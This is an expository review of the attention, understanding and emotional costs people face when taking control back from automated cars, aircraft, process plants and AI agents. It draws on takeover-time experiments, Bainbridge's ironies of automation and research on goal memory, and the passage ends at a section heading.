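# Taking Back Control from Highly Autonomous Systems: What It Costs People in Attention, Understanding and Emotion

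## What it means to take a task back from a machine

Machines now steer cars, fly aircraft and run power plants for long stretches without help, and AI software does office and programming work on its own. In most cases, a person still has to resume the work when the machine cannot continue. A handback is the return of the task from the machine to a person. A takeover is the person's part in the handback, which consists of noticing, understanding and resuming the task. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began to examine takeovers with pilots in the 1970s, and much of the recent work concerns drivers of automated cars.

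### One takeover, from signal to aftermath

*Highly automated driving*, a simulator experiment, gives an ordinary example. The car keeps its own speed and lane while the driver reads a text on a side screen. When the car reaches a situation it cannot manage, an alert appears on the side screen and an audio prompt sounds. The driver has eight seconds to take over by pressing a pedal, turning the steering wheel or pushing a button on it, and then stays in charge until he or she switches the automation on again.

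The alert and the prompt make up the takeover request, the machine's signal for the person to resume control. The eight seconds are the time budget, which runs from the request to the moment the system stops controlling or reaches the hazard. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists the usual psychological steps for the driver in that time: perceiving the warning, processing it, becoming aware of the situation, deciding, and bringing hands and feet back to the controls. Pfeifer, Pomiersky and Remlinger (2022), who take their scheme from Schäffer and colleagues, add that someone with a laptop on their knees also has to stow it and get the driver's place ready. They note that for a skilled driver the steps blend into one another.

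Takeover time is the time from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers read the international standard in two ways. Some measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel or a finger presses the button. Others measure until the driver consciously steers or brakes, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point, with good reason. The time people need to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is largely reflex, so it shows little about whether they have understood the situation.

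The car may still wander after the driver's first input. Stabilisation time runs from that input until control is as steady as in ordinary manual work. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers busy with something else had their hands on the wheel in roughly two seconds on average, but those who had been reading the news took nearly five to reach a safe position on the road. Drivers may take even longer to fully understand why the automation stopped and whether it will stop again at the next junction.

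Drivers can also take time to calm down after taking back control. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle than steering and speed, and *Coordination of Takeover Maneuvers in Highly Automated Driving Considering Driver Availability* reports clearly higher stress after takeovers. It therefore matters a lot when a takeover is considered to end. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes a scheme by Gold that ends the takeover when the driver brakes or steers, which leaves out both the stress that follows and the time drivers need to settle.

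### Four kinds of handback and three roles

People sometimes take a task back without a request from the machine. A planned handback is part of the task, as when a driver knows that the automation ends at the motorway exit. A requested handback begins with the machine's signal, which may come without warning after a sensor failure or at unexpected roadworks. In a silent failure, the machine stops doing the job properly and gives no signal, so the person has to notice the problem. A person may also decide to step in, rightly or wrongly, while the machine is still working.

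*Do you trust me?* explains that, on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, the driver of a Level 2 car must supervise it at all times, while the driver of a Level 3 car need only respond to its requests to take over. A Level 2 driver is therefore responsible for catching a silent failure, in which the car makes no request, but a Level 3 driver has not been told to look for one. Silent failures also complicate the standard measure, takeover time, which is counted from the request. Without a request, researchers have to count from the failure itself, and it may be hard to determine when that occurred.

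Lu, Cabrall and colleagues define a driving state by who does each of three jobs: steering, speed control and monitoring. They define a transition as any change from one state to another, so a driver who only has to start monitoring again takes back a job even if they don't touch the steering wheel.

Unlike a driver, who operates one car, a remote operator may watch a fleet of driverless cars. *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments* explains that such fleets are appealing because not every vehicle needs help at once, so a company can employ fewer operators than it has vehicles. When a vehicle does need help, the operator has to identify it and then work out what is wrong, probably without having followed its trip.

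A manager or developer who delegates to AI agents is in a third position. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step work and takes actions on a user's behalf. Someone who takes a task back from an agent often has to reconstruct a long chain of decisions that no person made, but seldom has to handle an emergency within seconds.

The examples below are illustrations, one for each combination.

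| Handback | Operator of one machine | Supervisor of many | Manager or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | A driver resumes control before the motorway exit | A remote operator parks each car at the depot | A developer reviews an agent's work at an agreed checkpoint |
| Requested | The car signals that it cannot pass the roadworks | A stopped car sends a call for help | An agent halts and asks for a decision |
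| Silent failure | The car drifts across the lane marking without a warning | A car blocks a junction and sends no call | An agent delivers a plausible result that is wrong |
| Own decision | A driver brakes because the gap ahead looks too small | An operator stops a car that is heading for a flooded street | A manager cancels a task halfway |

### Situation awareness and the loop

When the alert appears, the driver lacks situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995 with three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A driver may perceive a row of cones and a lorry in the mirror, understand that the lane is closing and the lorry is gaining, and anticipate that the gap will be gone before the cones begin. Each level depends on the one below, so a driver who has not yet looked in the mirror cannot anticipate what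 the lorry will do.

The related phrase "out of the loop" has been used more loosely. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace an early use to a 1972 patent for aircraft control, which did not define it. They formed a working group of researchers and carmakers from three continents, whose members disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

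Merat and colleagues treat the three conditions as regions of a continuum, and they insist that monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at it. They also describe driving as nested loops. The innermost loop covers moment-to-moment steering and braking, the middle one covers manoeuvres such as lane changes, and the outermost covers the choice of route. A passenger-like driver can remain in the outermost loop while being entirely out of the other two. A developer who remembers exactly what the software should do but has no idea how the agent went about it is probably in a similar position.

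A person is out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to control it because a machine has been running it. Outside cars, this narrower meaning is the useful one because a daydreaming manual driver has nothing to take back. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe the same problem in cockpits and power plants and connect it with complacency and declining vigilance over time. People must step in when the machine fails but have little to do in between, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the ironies of automation.

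The phrase "in the loop" can mislead readers of AI policy, where its meaning differs from the psychological one. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* explains that, in policy writing, a human is "in the loop" when the system needs that person's participation, often to authorise its actions, and "on the loop" when the person may monitor and intervene. These definitions describe procedure, so a manager who approves forty actions without understanding them is in the loop by the policy definition but not by the psychological one. *Let Me Take Over* sensibly argues that the best position depends on the person's role and the context, and that a fixed human presence does not by itself preserve control.

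### Three costs, and what the instruments miss

A takeover places cognitive, sensory and emotional demands on a person. The cognitive demand is the effort of rebuilding understanding. The sensory demand comes from what the person sees, hears and feels, such as alarms, displays, noise and motion. There can be too much of this input, as in an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short period than an operator can read and act on. There can also be too little. Merat and colleagues point out that people drive by sound and the feel of the controls as well as by sight, and that automated control reduces those cues.

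The emotional effects include startle, a fast bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. Surprise, by contrast, is a reaction to an event that contradicts what the person expected and needs explaining. Stress can follow either, and distress can last long after the event. In practice, the effects on attention, understanding and emotion overlap. For example, a loud alarm burdens the senses and can also startle people and interrupt their thinking. This is one reason no single instrument measures all the effects of a takeover.

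Reaction time is the most popular measure because it is easy to record and looks objective. Yet Kühn warns that takeover time alone cannot measure quality, since a driver may take over quickly but unsafely, without fully understanding the situation. Studies also use different thresholds for the driver's first input. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, counted 1 degree of steering or 1% of brake travel, well below the limits that Liang and colleagues report, and their simulator logged the controls only once a second. Averages also hide the minority of drivers who need far longer than the rest, and for whom a time budget is most likely to be too short.

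Frozen-screen questions come closest to measuring situation awareness as Endsley defines it. The researcher pauses the simulation, blanks the displays and asks what was where, what it meant and what would have happened next, so the method can probe all three levels. But the pause interrupts the process under study, the answers rely on memory, and people who expect questions may start to watch for the answers. The method also can't be used on a real motorway, because the traffic can't be paused.

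Eye trackers can measure awareness without interrupting the driver. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recorded pupil size, fixations (how long the eyes rest on one point) and saccades (the jumps between points) during the five seconds before a takeover request, and combined them into one awareness score. Drivers with higher scores responded faster. But the researchers assumed that large pupils and long fixations mean poorer awareness and that long saccades mean better awareness. They did not check the score, which they call a proxy, against questions about the road, even though a person can look straight at a hazard and fail to take it in. They could use data from only 27 of 42 drivers. Their best prediction model was right 82% of the time, but they tested it on only about 22 trials (a fifth of 108), and it predicted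 when a driver would press a button, not whether the driver could then handle the car.

Researchers usually measure workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task demands, with a questionnaire. Azimi and colleagues had the car brought to a safe stop after every takeover and gave their 38 drivers the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate factors such as mental demand and effort. Because the ratings cover the whole event, ten seconds of panic and a minute of boredom can combine into a middling score. People also cannot report a demand they never noticed.

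Heart rate and skin conductance can be recorded continuously without asking the driver anything, but they are poor at distinguishing stress from other states. Liang and colleagues note that researchers use heart rate and its variability as signs of both drowsiness and workload, and fear, effort and movement can all affect the same readings. Azimi and colleagues calculated heart-rate variability from the differences between successive heartbeat intervals, excluding the first and last five seconds of each stretch of automated driving. This is a reasonable way to get a clean signal, but the result describes the driver before the handback, not during it. The team also lost the physiological data of four drivers because a device did not record, and the brain-sensor data of nine because of a mistake in procedure.

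Self-report, in interviews or questionnaires, is the only direct way to learn what the person felt, and nearly the only way to learn about distress weeks later. But it is distorted by faulty memory, embarrassment and knowledge of how things turned out. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several measures, which is surely right, though the measures may not agree. In the experiment by Azimi and colleagues, the type of hazard affected driving far more than a conversation or a memory task did, while the bodily and brain measures varied less consistently, so "readiness to take over" may not be a single quantity.

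### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory explains why takeovers are hard and suggests what to study, but a theory based on pilots may not apply to programmers, and only observation can show whether it does. Experiments can establish causes because they vary one condition at a time. However, most experiments on takeover requests use driving simulators, as *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* notes, and Liang and colleagues found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Wan and colleagues could not rule out that nervousness or curiosity about the simulator made their volunteers more alert.

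Records from systems in use cover situations with real consequences, including rare events that no laboratory would stage. However, they contain what the machine logged and seldom what the person understood. Surveys can reach people in ordinary jobs and detect strain that logs miss, but they cannot establish its cause, and the people who reply may be those with the most to complain about. Investigation reports reconstruct a single failure in great detail, sometimes second by second. Investigators open a case because something went wrong, so their reports don't show how often people took over from the same machine without trouble.

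## Theory: why understanding has to be rebuilt after delegation

The best-known account of why takeovers are hard, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), comes from process plants, where operators monitor continuous industrial production from a control room. Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers people unreliable will automate everything possible and leave the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection, often with little support for the operator, and they include taking over when the automation fails.

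Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, connects Bainbridge's paper with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. After investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident, managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Bainbridge thought such systems would not remove the difficulty. She wrote that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

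### Skill, knowledge and the running picture

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that physical skills decay with disuse, especially the sense of how strongly and when to act, so a formerly experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner after a long period of watching. Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action before choosing the next. If a reading then looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. The extra corrections add to the workload when the fault already requires unusual actions.

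Later evidence supports this argument better for cognitive skills than for manual ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven et al., 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' manual flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that instrument scanning and manual control remained strong even in pilots who said they seldom practised them, but that other skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

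The science news service Inside Science describes how the crews flew with less and less automation. With the autopilot off, they carried out the computer's instructions by hand. They then lost the flight director, which gives those instructions, and had to work out where to steer from the instruments. Casner saw the problems that worried him when everything was off and the pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were, where they were going and where they should be going. Casner and colleagues also cite 1971 work by Mengelkoch, in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months of inactivity. Whether manual skills hold up is still unsettled, however, because Haslbeck and Hoermann reported in 2016 that automation erodes airline pilots' fine motor skills, which are close to the skills Bainbridge had in mind.

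An operator also needs to know how the process behaves, especially when a fault calls for a strategy that no procedure covers. Knowledge is harder to recall when people seldom use it. Bainbridge's example was a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and not thought about since. She added that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it and will remember less. The first automated plants had an advantage because their supervisors had once run the process by hand, but later generations would not have that experience. A developer who has only reviewed an AI agent's code may lack it too.

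The third thing an operator needs is knowledge of what the process is doing now, which Bainbridge called working storage. Operators remember the results of predictions and decisions they have already made and will need later, rather than raw readings. For example, an operator may not remember the exact level in a tank, but knows that it will be full before the next batch and has already decided to open a valve when the pump stops. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

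Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has no such half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that operators who have to act quickly can use only minimum information, and cannot make decisions based on wide knowledge of the plant until they have had time to check and think. A good display of current values does not solve this, because operators still have to work out what the values imply.

Bainbridge's figure of a quarter to half an hour is an observation about working habits, and she gave no measurements to support it. It comes from large plants with many variables, so it cannot serve as an estimate for drivers, who have far fewer things to track. The reasoning still applies to drivers, since a driver with both hands back on the wheel may not yet understand the traffic.

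### How an interrupted intention fades and returns

An operator's running picture includes intentions, such as checking a pump after the next batch. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) presents a mathematical model of how people lose and recover intentions when they have to set a task aside. The model treats a goal as an ordinary memory, which fades and has to compete with other memories. Many earlier theories instead assumed that the mind stores its goals in a stack, with the newest on top and the rest below in perfect order.

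In their model every goal has a level of activation. When people ask themselves what they were doing, they retrieve whichever goal is most active at that moment. Apart from random fluctuation and the effect of reminders, the activation $m$ is

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $n$ is how often the person has retrieved the goal and $T$ is the number of seconds since it was formed. Suppose that a person retrieves a new goal 15 times in quick succession, which takes about 1.5 seconds in the model, and then turns to something else. The activation drops to zero, the threshold below which retrieval fails, after 225 seconds, because the square root of 225 is 15. Thirty retrievals would make the goal last four times as long, but it would then interfere more with the goals that come after it. This is only an illustration of the formula. It does not predict how long an operator will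 remember to check a pump.

Newer goals will often crowd out the old one well before it reaches the threshold. According to Altmann and Trafton, only a cue can then bring it back, meaning something the person sees or thinks of that is linked to the goal. The link has to form before the person leaves the task, so a reminder that appears only afterwards is of little use. They tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from peg to peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Players have to set aside the goal of moving a large disk while they move the smaller ones off it. The researchers estimated that a new goal arose about every seven seconds and that it was roughly optimal to spend one to two seconds fixing each goal in memory, which agreed with how long players paused to plan.

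The model also makes predictions about interruptions, and these have held up well over short periods. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found in three experiments that people took longer to resume a task after longer or more demanding interruptions. The pattern fitted gradual decay for interruptions of up to a minute. *Interruption of the tower of London task*, by Hodgetts and Jones, found the same two effects in a related puzzle. Their *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* (2006) found that people retrieved the suspended goal more easily if they had a brief moment to take in visual cues before the interruption, and less easily if the cues changed afterwards.

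A brief warning before an interruption helps some people more than others. Morgan, Patrick and Tiley, in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, gave people five seconds' warning before interrupting them in a copying task. The warning helped people resume from memory when the original took the most effort to look at, presumably because they had been memorising it instead of relying on another look. If so, a supervisor who can call up any value at any time may remember little when the display fails.

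The model suggests that a takeover may depend partly on what happens when the person hands the task to the machine. A driver who has linked "take the exit" to a particular bridge is more likely to remember it when the bridge appears. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extends the model to intentions like this one, which depend on a later cue in the surroundings.

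Unlike the puzzles in these experiments, a delegated task keeps changing while the person is away from it. A driver who takes back control may recover the intention to overtake a lorry that turned off ten minutes ago. No cue can remind a developer of a decision that an AI agent made, because the developer never had it in memory. Altmann and Trafton explain how people lose what they once had in mind, but Bainbridge was also concerned with knowledge that never forms because the machine is doing the work.

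### Watching as a job

An operator who only monitors the system can call a supervisor if something goes wrong, but the supervisor's skills decay too. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

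Even an attentive operator can't check in real time that the computer decides correctly, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace where the disagreement begins.

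An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch mentions, supports her doubts about monitoring. Operators noticed failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored an automatic one. Researchers still dispute whether more automation makes failures worse, and Endsley and Kiris carried out a well-known experiment on this question.

Monitoring can also be hard on the people who do it. Bainbridge considered a job that is both very boring and very responsible one of the worst kinds, particularly when it gives people no chance to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility requires. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Skilled operators know they can take over if they have to,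 and their skill is a large part of their status, both at work and outside it. When the job shrinks to monitoring, they may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justifies.

Bainbridge had somewhat better evidence on stress than the night-shift anecdote. A preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues compared features of control systems with what operators said about their health and sense of achievement. Operators reported less stress and better health where the information was coherent and the process was complex but easy to control, whether manually or through adequate automation. They reported more stress and poorer health where the process was fast, or where they often had to take actions that they could not carry out directly at the interface. These correlations cannot show what caused the stress, but they give no reason to think that automation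 is stressful in itself, and a lack of control seems a more likely cause.

### Who should respond to a failure

Bainbridge argued that the response to a failure should depend on how fast it develops and how much it would cost to stop the process, so having a person take over is not always the right response.

| Situation | Who responds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | The machine shuts the process down | None |
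| The process must keep going, and the failure develops within a few seconds | The machine responds automatically | The response must be reliable, whatever the investment |
| The process must keep going, and the failure is less fast | A person buys time with overlearned actions | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator that covers every category of failure |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person works out what is wrong and then acts | The process must stay safe in the meantime |

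Overlearned actions are practised far beyond the first success, until they need hardly any thought. If there are too many for a person to carry out in time, Bainbridge would automate some and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. A very fast failure gives no earlier signs, so even a complete, up-to-date picture of the process would not help the operator. She wrote that if such a failure has no reliable automatic response and its consequences are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

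The rule applies to an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft has to stay in the air, so shutting down is impossible, and the pilot has no spare minutes to diagnose the problem. But a pilot at a safe height usually has enough time to push the nose down and regain speed. If the automation cannot recover the aircraft itself, the stall belongs in the third row of the table, where the pilot makes a drilled response and finds out the cause afterwards.

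Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested how well such a response holds up. Twenty airline pilots, with about 7,000 flying hours on average, practised recovering from eight dangerous situations in a simulator, including four stalls. They repeated the last stall until they could push the nose down quickly and forcefully enough, which took most of them two or three attempts. Each pilot then faced a new stall twice. In it, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim, which sets the aircraft's resting position, moved towards nose-up.

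In one condition, the pilots knew that a stall was coming. In the other, the researchers told them that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement, then asked them to rate their sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers just as the stall began. Half of the pilots had the surprise first, and half had it second. The researchers scored four elements of the recovery: switching off the automatic throttle first, starting with a nose-down input, pushing long enough to silence the stall warning, and using the trim to help. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they had practised the procedure shortly before.

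This is a problem for the third row of the table, because drilled actions give people time only if they recognise when to use them. Bainbridge might have replied, fairly, that a few successful attempts in an unfamiliar simulator are not overlearning. The surprise condition also drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments, so distraction may explain part of the difference. But most people who have to take over from a machine get less practice than these pilots did. A driver with eight seconds to respond also belongs in the third row, and few drivers have rehearsed a takeover in a simulator.

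### Letting go of the wrong explanation

Landman and colleagues attribute the result to what pilots have to do before they can use a procedure. People understand a situation through a frame, a structure of knowledge that links separate observations and gives them meaning. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) gives the example of a farmer, a sailor and a meteorologist watching the same weather. Each looks for different signs and forms a different picture, depending on their goals and expertise. People also form expectations from their frame. When an observation does not fit, they are surprised and have to elaborate the frame or replace it.

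Replacing a frame, or reframing, is difficult because the old frame still directs attention. A pilot who expects an illusion of movement will tend to interpret a strange sensation as part of it. Rankin and colleagues note that people often rationalise anomalies to fit the frame, and may hold on to a narrow interpretation despite contradictory evidence. They describe experts as people who can recognise the cues that should break a frame and then find a more useful one. The pilot therefore has to doubt the first explanation before looking for another, and may have none for a while. Possible results include confusion, a loss of grip on the situation and the adoption of another wrong frame, according to Landman and colleagues.

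Stress can make this worse, since reframing takes deliberate thought. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects*, people under stress may rely more on intuition and choose a frame that comes easily to mind from a recent experience but fits only partly. Automation can also hide evidence that the old frame is wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may camouflage a failure by correcting for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than get worse gradually, as overloaded people tend to, even though engineers had counted this gradual decline as a human advantage over machines.

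Reframing also offers an alternative to saying that someone "lost situation awareness". Rankin and colleagues object that this phrase suggests a lapse of attention, when the pilot may have been attentive but looking for the wrong thing. They cite a 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in their usual training context, but failed to recognise similar events and recall the right response in a different context. Inattention does not explain this very well, since the same pilots coped when they knew what kind of event to expect.

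Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots, most of them experienced, and collected 48 cases of surprise, whose difficulties they sorted into nine categories. The pilots struggled with subtle cues, uncertainty about what the automation was doing, and competing goals with very little time. The researchers treated these accounts as approximate, given the usual weaknesses of self-report, and drew no quantitative conclusions. The interviews are useful for learning how pilots experience reframing, but not for estimating how often it fails.

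### What would count against the theory

Researchers could test Bainbridge's description of running knowledge by using the frozen-screen method to ask operators separately about current values and about what will happen next. If operators mainly lack predictions and decisions, extra time before a takeover should improve their answers about what will happen next more than their answers about current values, which they can read off the display. If extra time improved only their memory for the readings, her description would be wrong.

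Her warning about later generations can also be tested, at least in principle. If she is right, supervisors who once did the work by hand should handle failures better than those who never did. Simply comparing the two groups would not settle the matter, because the first will usually be older and will have had different training. A fair test would have to give some new operators a period of manual work and others none, then compare how they handle failures later.

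Other parts of the argument are plausible but hard to test. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. This follows from her point about disuse, but a system that rarely fails provides few failures to study. Simulators also cannot present faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore proposed teaching operators general strategies, and she found it ironic that companies trained them to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

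Frames are the hardest part to study because nobody can observe them. Explaining a pilot's mistake by a wrong frame is circular if the mistake is the only evidence for that frame. Landman and colleagues avoided this by creating the false expectation themselves before they measured anything. In the preprint *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) tried to measure the process itself by recording what people did as they made sense of ambiguous situations. Their intervention led people to do more to prepare for contingencies. Several behaviours they had expected to matter, such as managing time efficiently before starting to solve the problem, were also associated with better performance, but these associations were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

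## Driving experiments: how long it takes to resume control

In a driving simulator, researchers can repeat the same near-crash without hurting anyone. In the standard experiment, the simulated car drives itself for a few minutes while the volunteer reads, plays a game or does a memory task. The car issues a takeover request when a hazard is a fixed number of seconds ahead. Researchers record how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake, and whether the car gets past the hazard safely.

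The eight-second takeover in *Highly automated driving*, published in December 2025, was a hard version of this experiment. The car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h while the volunteer read for about six minutes. The vehicle in front then moved to the left lane, revealing a stationary car about 245 metres ahead. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left lane, and the first was in the volunteer's blind spot three seconds after the request. The volunteer could change lanes between the two faster cars, slow down and change lanes behind them, or stop.

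Fifty of the 113 drivers collided with another vehicle, usually the first fast car. Of the rest, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and pulled out behind the second fast car, and 22 pulled out between the two. The researchers had chosen a scenario that split drivers fairly evenly in earlier work, so the 44% collision rate does not indicate the risk on an ordinary motorway. They also excluded five people because of technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control or not responding, so the true failure rate in this scenario may be a little higher. Many of these drivers could not choose a safe gap and reach it in eight seconds, although that is ample time to turn a steering wheel.

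### From the request to the first input

The fullest recent summary is the June 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, which cites a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 seconds in another, and the average of these means was 2.72 seconds. This wide range suggests that the studies measured people in very different circumstances, and that no single figure can represent human takeover time.

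Much of the difference comes from time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), pointed out that earlier experiments had focused on emergencies, although most handbacks would probably be routine, as at a motorway exit. They asked 26 drivers to take over when prompted, with no hazard ahead and no deadline. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. Their times were longer and more varied when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the car.

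Takeover time always reflects both what the driver can do and what the situation demands. A driver who takes 20 seconds in this experiment may be finishing a sentence and checking the mirrors, and would not necessarily need that long in an emergency. Drivers in emergencies had to act whether or not they were ready, so their short times do not show that two or three seconds are enough.

Times measured in simulators do not always match those in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Volunteers in a simulator may be more relaxed because a crash cannot hurt them, but they may also be more alert because they know the researchers are probably about to test them. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, and it may depend on the experiment.

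### Why the average driver is the wrong driver to plan for

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, as Liang and colleagues report, because nobody can balance out the slow minority by responding in less than no time. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithms. These values are invented, though the mean comes out close to the average in the meta-analysis:

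$$\text{mean} = 2.5\,e^{0.5^2/2} \approx 2.8\ \text{s}$$

$$95\text{th percentile} = 2.5\,e^{1.645 \times 0.5} \approx 5.7\ \text{s}, \qquad 99\text{th percentile} = 2.5\,e^{2.326 \times 0.5} \approx 8.0\ \text{s}$$

Even if a carmaker allowed twice the mean time, one driver in twenty would therefore not have touched the controls when that time ran out. Over a million requests, that would happen about 50,000 times.

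Drivers also need time after the first input to avoid the hazard. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, researchers left 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds between the takeover and the hazard. Drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. The table applies this 4-second minimum to the same invented distribution.

| Time budget | Drivers with no input before the time runs out | Drivers with less than 4 s left after their first input |
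|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 8.3% | 96.7% |
| 7 s | 2.0% | 35.8% |
| 8 s | 1.0% | 17.4% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| 12 s | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With a budget of 7 seconds, nearly everyone responds in time, but more than a third of drivers have too little time left to deal with the hazard comfortably. The calculation assumes that people respond equally fast whatever the budget, but they take longer when they have more time. Longer budgets would therefore probably help somewhat less than the table suggests.

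### Hands first, understanding later

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured how quickly people come to understand the traffic around them. Thirty-four people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road seen from the driver's seat. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated whether each was faster or slower than their own.

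People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes over after 8 seconds may therefore know that there is a car in the next lane but not how fast it is gaining, which the drivers in *Highly automated driving* needed to know to choose a gap. The participants only watched, with no car to control and no alarm sounding, so drivers probably need longer in a real takeover.

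*Highly automated driving* provides some support for this from an actual takeover. After the drive, the volunteers were given a picture of their own car and the obstacle, and had to add the other cars and their relative speeds. Those who had avoided a collision scored higher, although the difference was only just statistically significant, and having already crashed or escaped may also have affected what they remembered. In a model based on their separate test results, drivers with a better memory for positions were more likely to succeed, as were those who drove more each year. The model classified about 71% of drivers correctly, which is better than chance but far too inaccurate for deciding who should have an automated car.

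Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) separate the speed of a takeover from its quality more directly in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They had 57 drivers take over nine times each on a simulated motorway, with seven seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead. They varied the traffic from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the difficulty of a memory task in which drivers had to spot when a blue box returned to an earlier position. After each takeover, the drivers rated their situation awareness, their capability and the demands of the situation. The researchers calculated "spare capacity" by subtracting the demands from the capability.

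Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their most reflexive actions. Spare capacity better predicted the quality of the takeover, measured by both the drivers' own ratings and the car's path. This suggests that a driver can notice a problem promptly but have too little capacity left to handle it well. The finding is only predictive, however, and the method may have produced part of it. Drivers rated their capability and satisfaction in the same questionnaire straight after the event, so a driver who had handled the manoeuvre badly would probably rate both low. The automation had also been driving for no more than a minute before each request, which is hardly long enough for drivers to become bored.

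Results on experience and training fit the same pattern. *Highly automated driving* cites experiments in which novice and experienced drivers had similar takeover times, but the experienced drivers performed better once in control. It also describes a training experiment in which people who had practised takeovers regained control faster than those who had read instructions or followed a tutorial, but did not scan the road any more usefully. Practice may mostly speed up the physical response. If so, a carmaker that judges its training by reaction time alone could overestimate how prepared drivers are.

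### How long the car takes to settle

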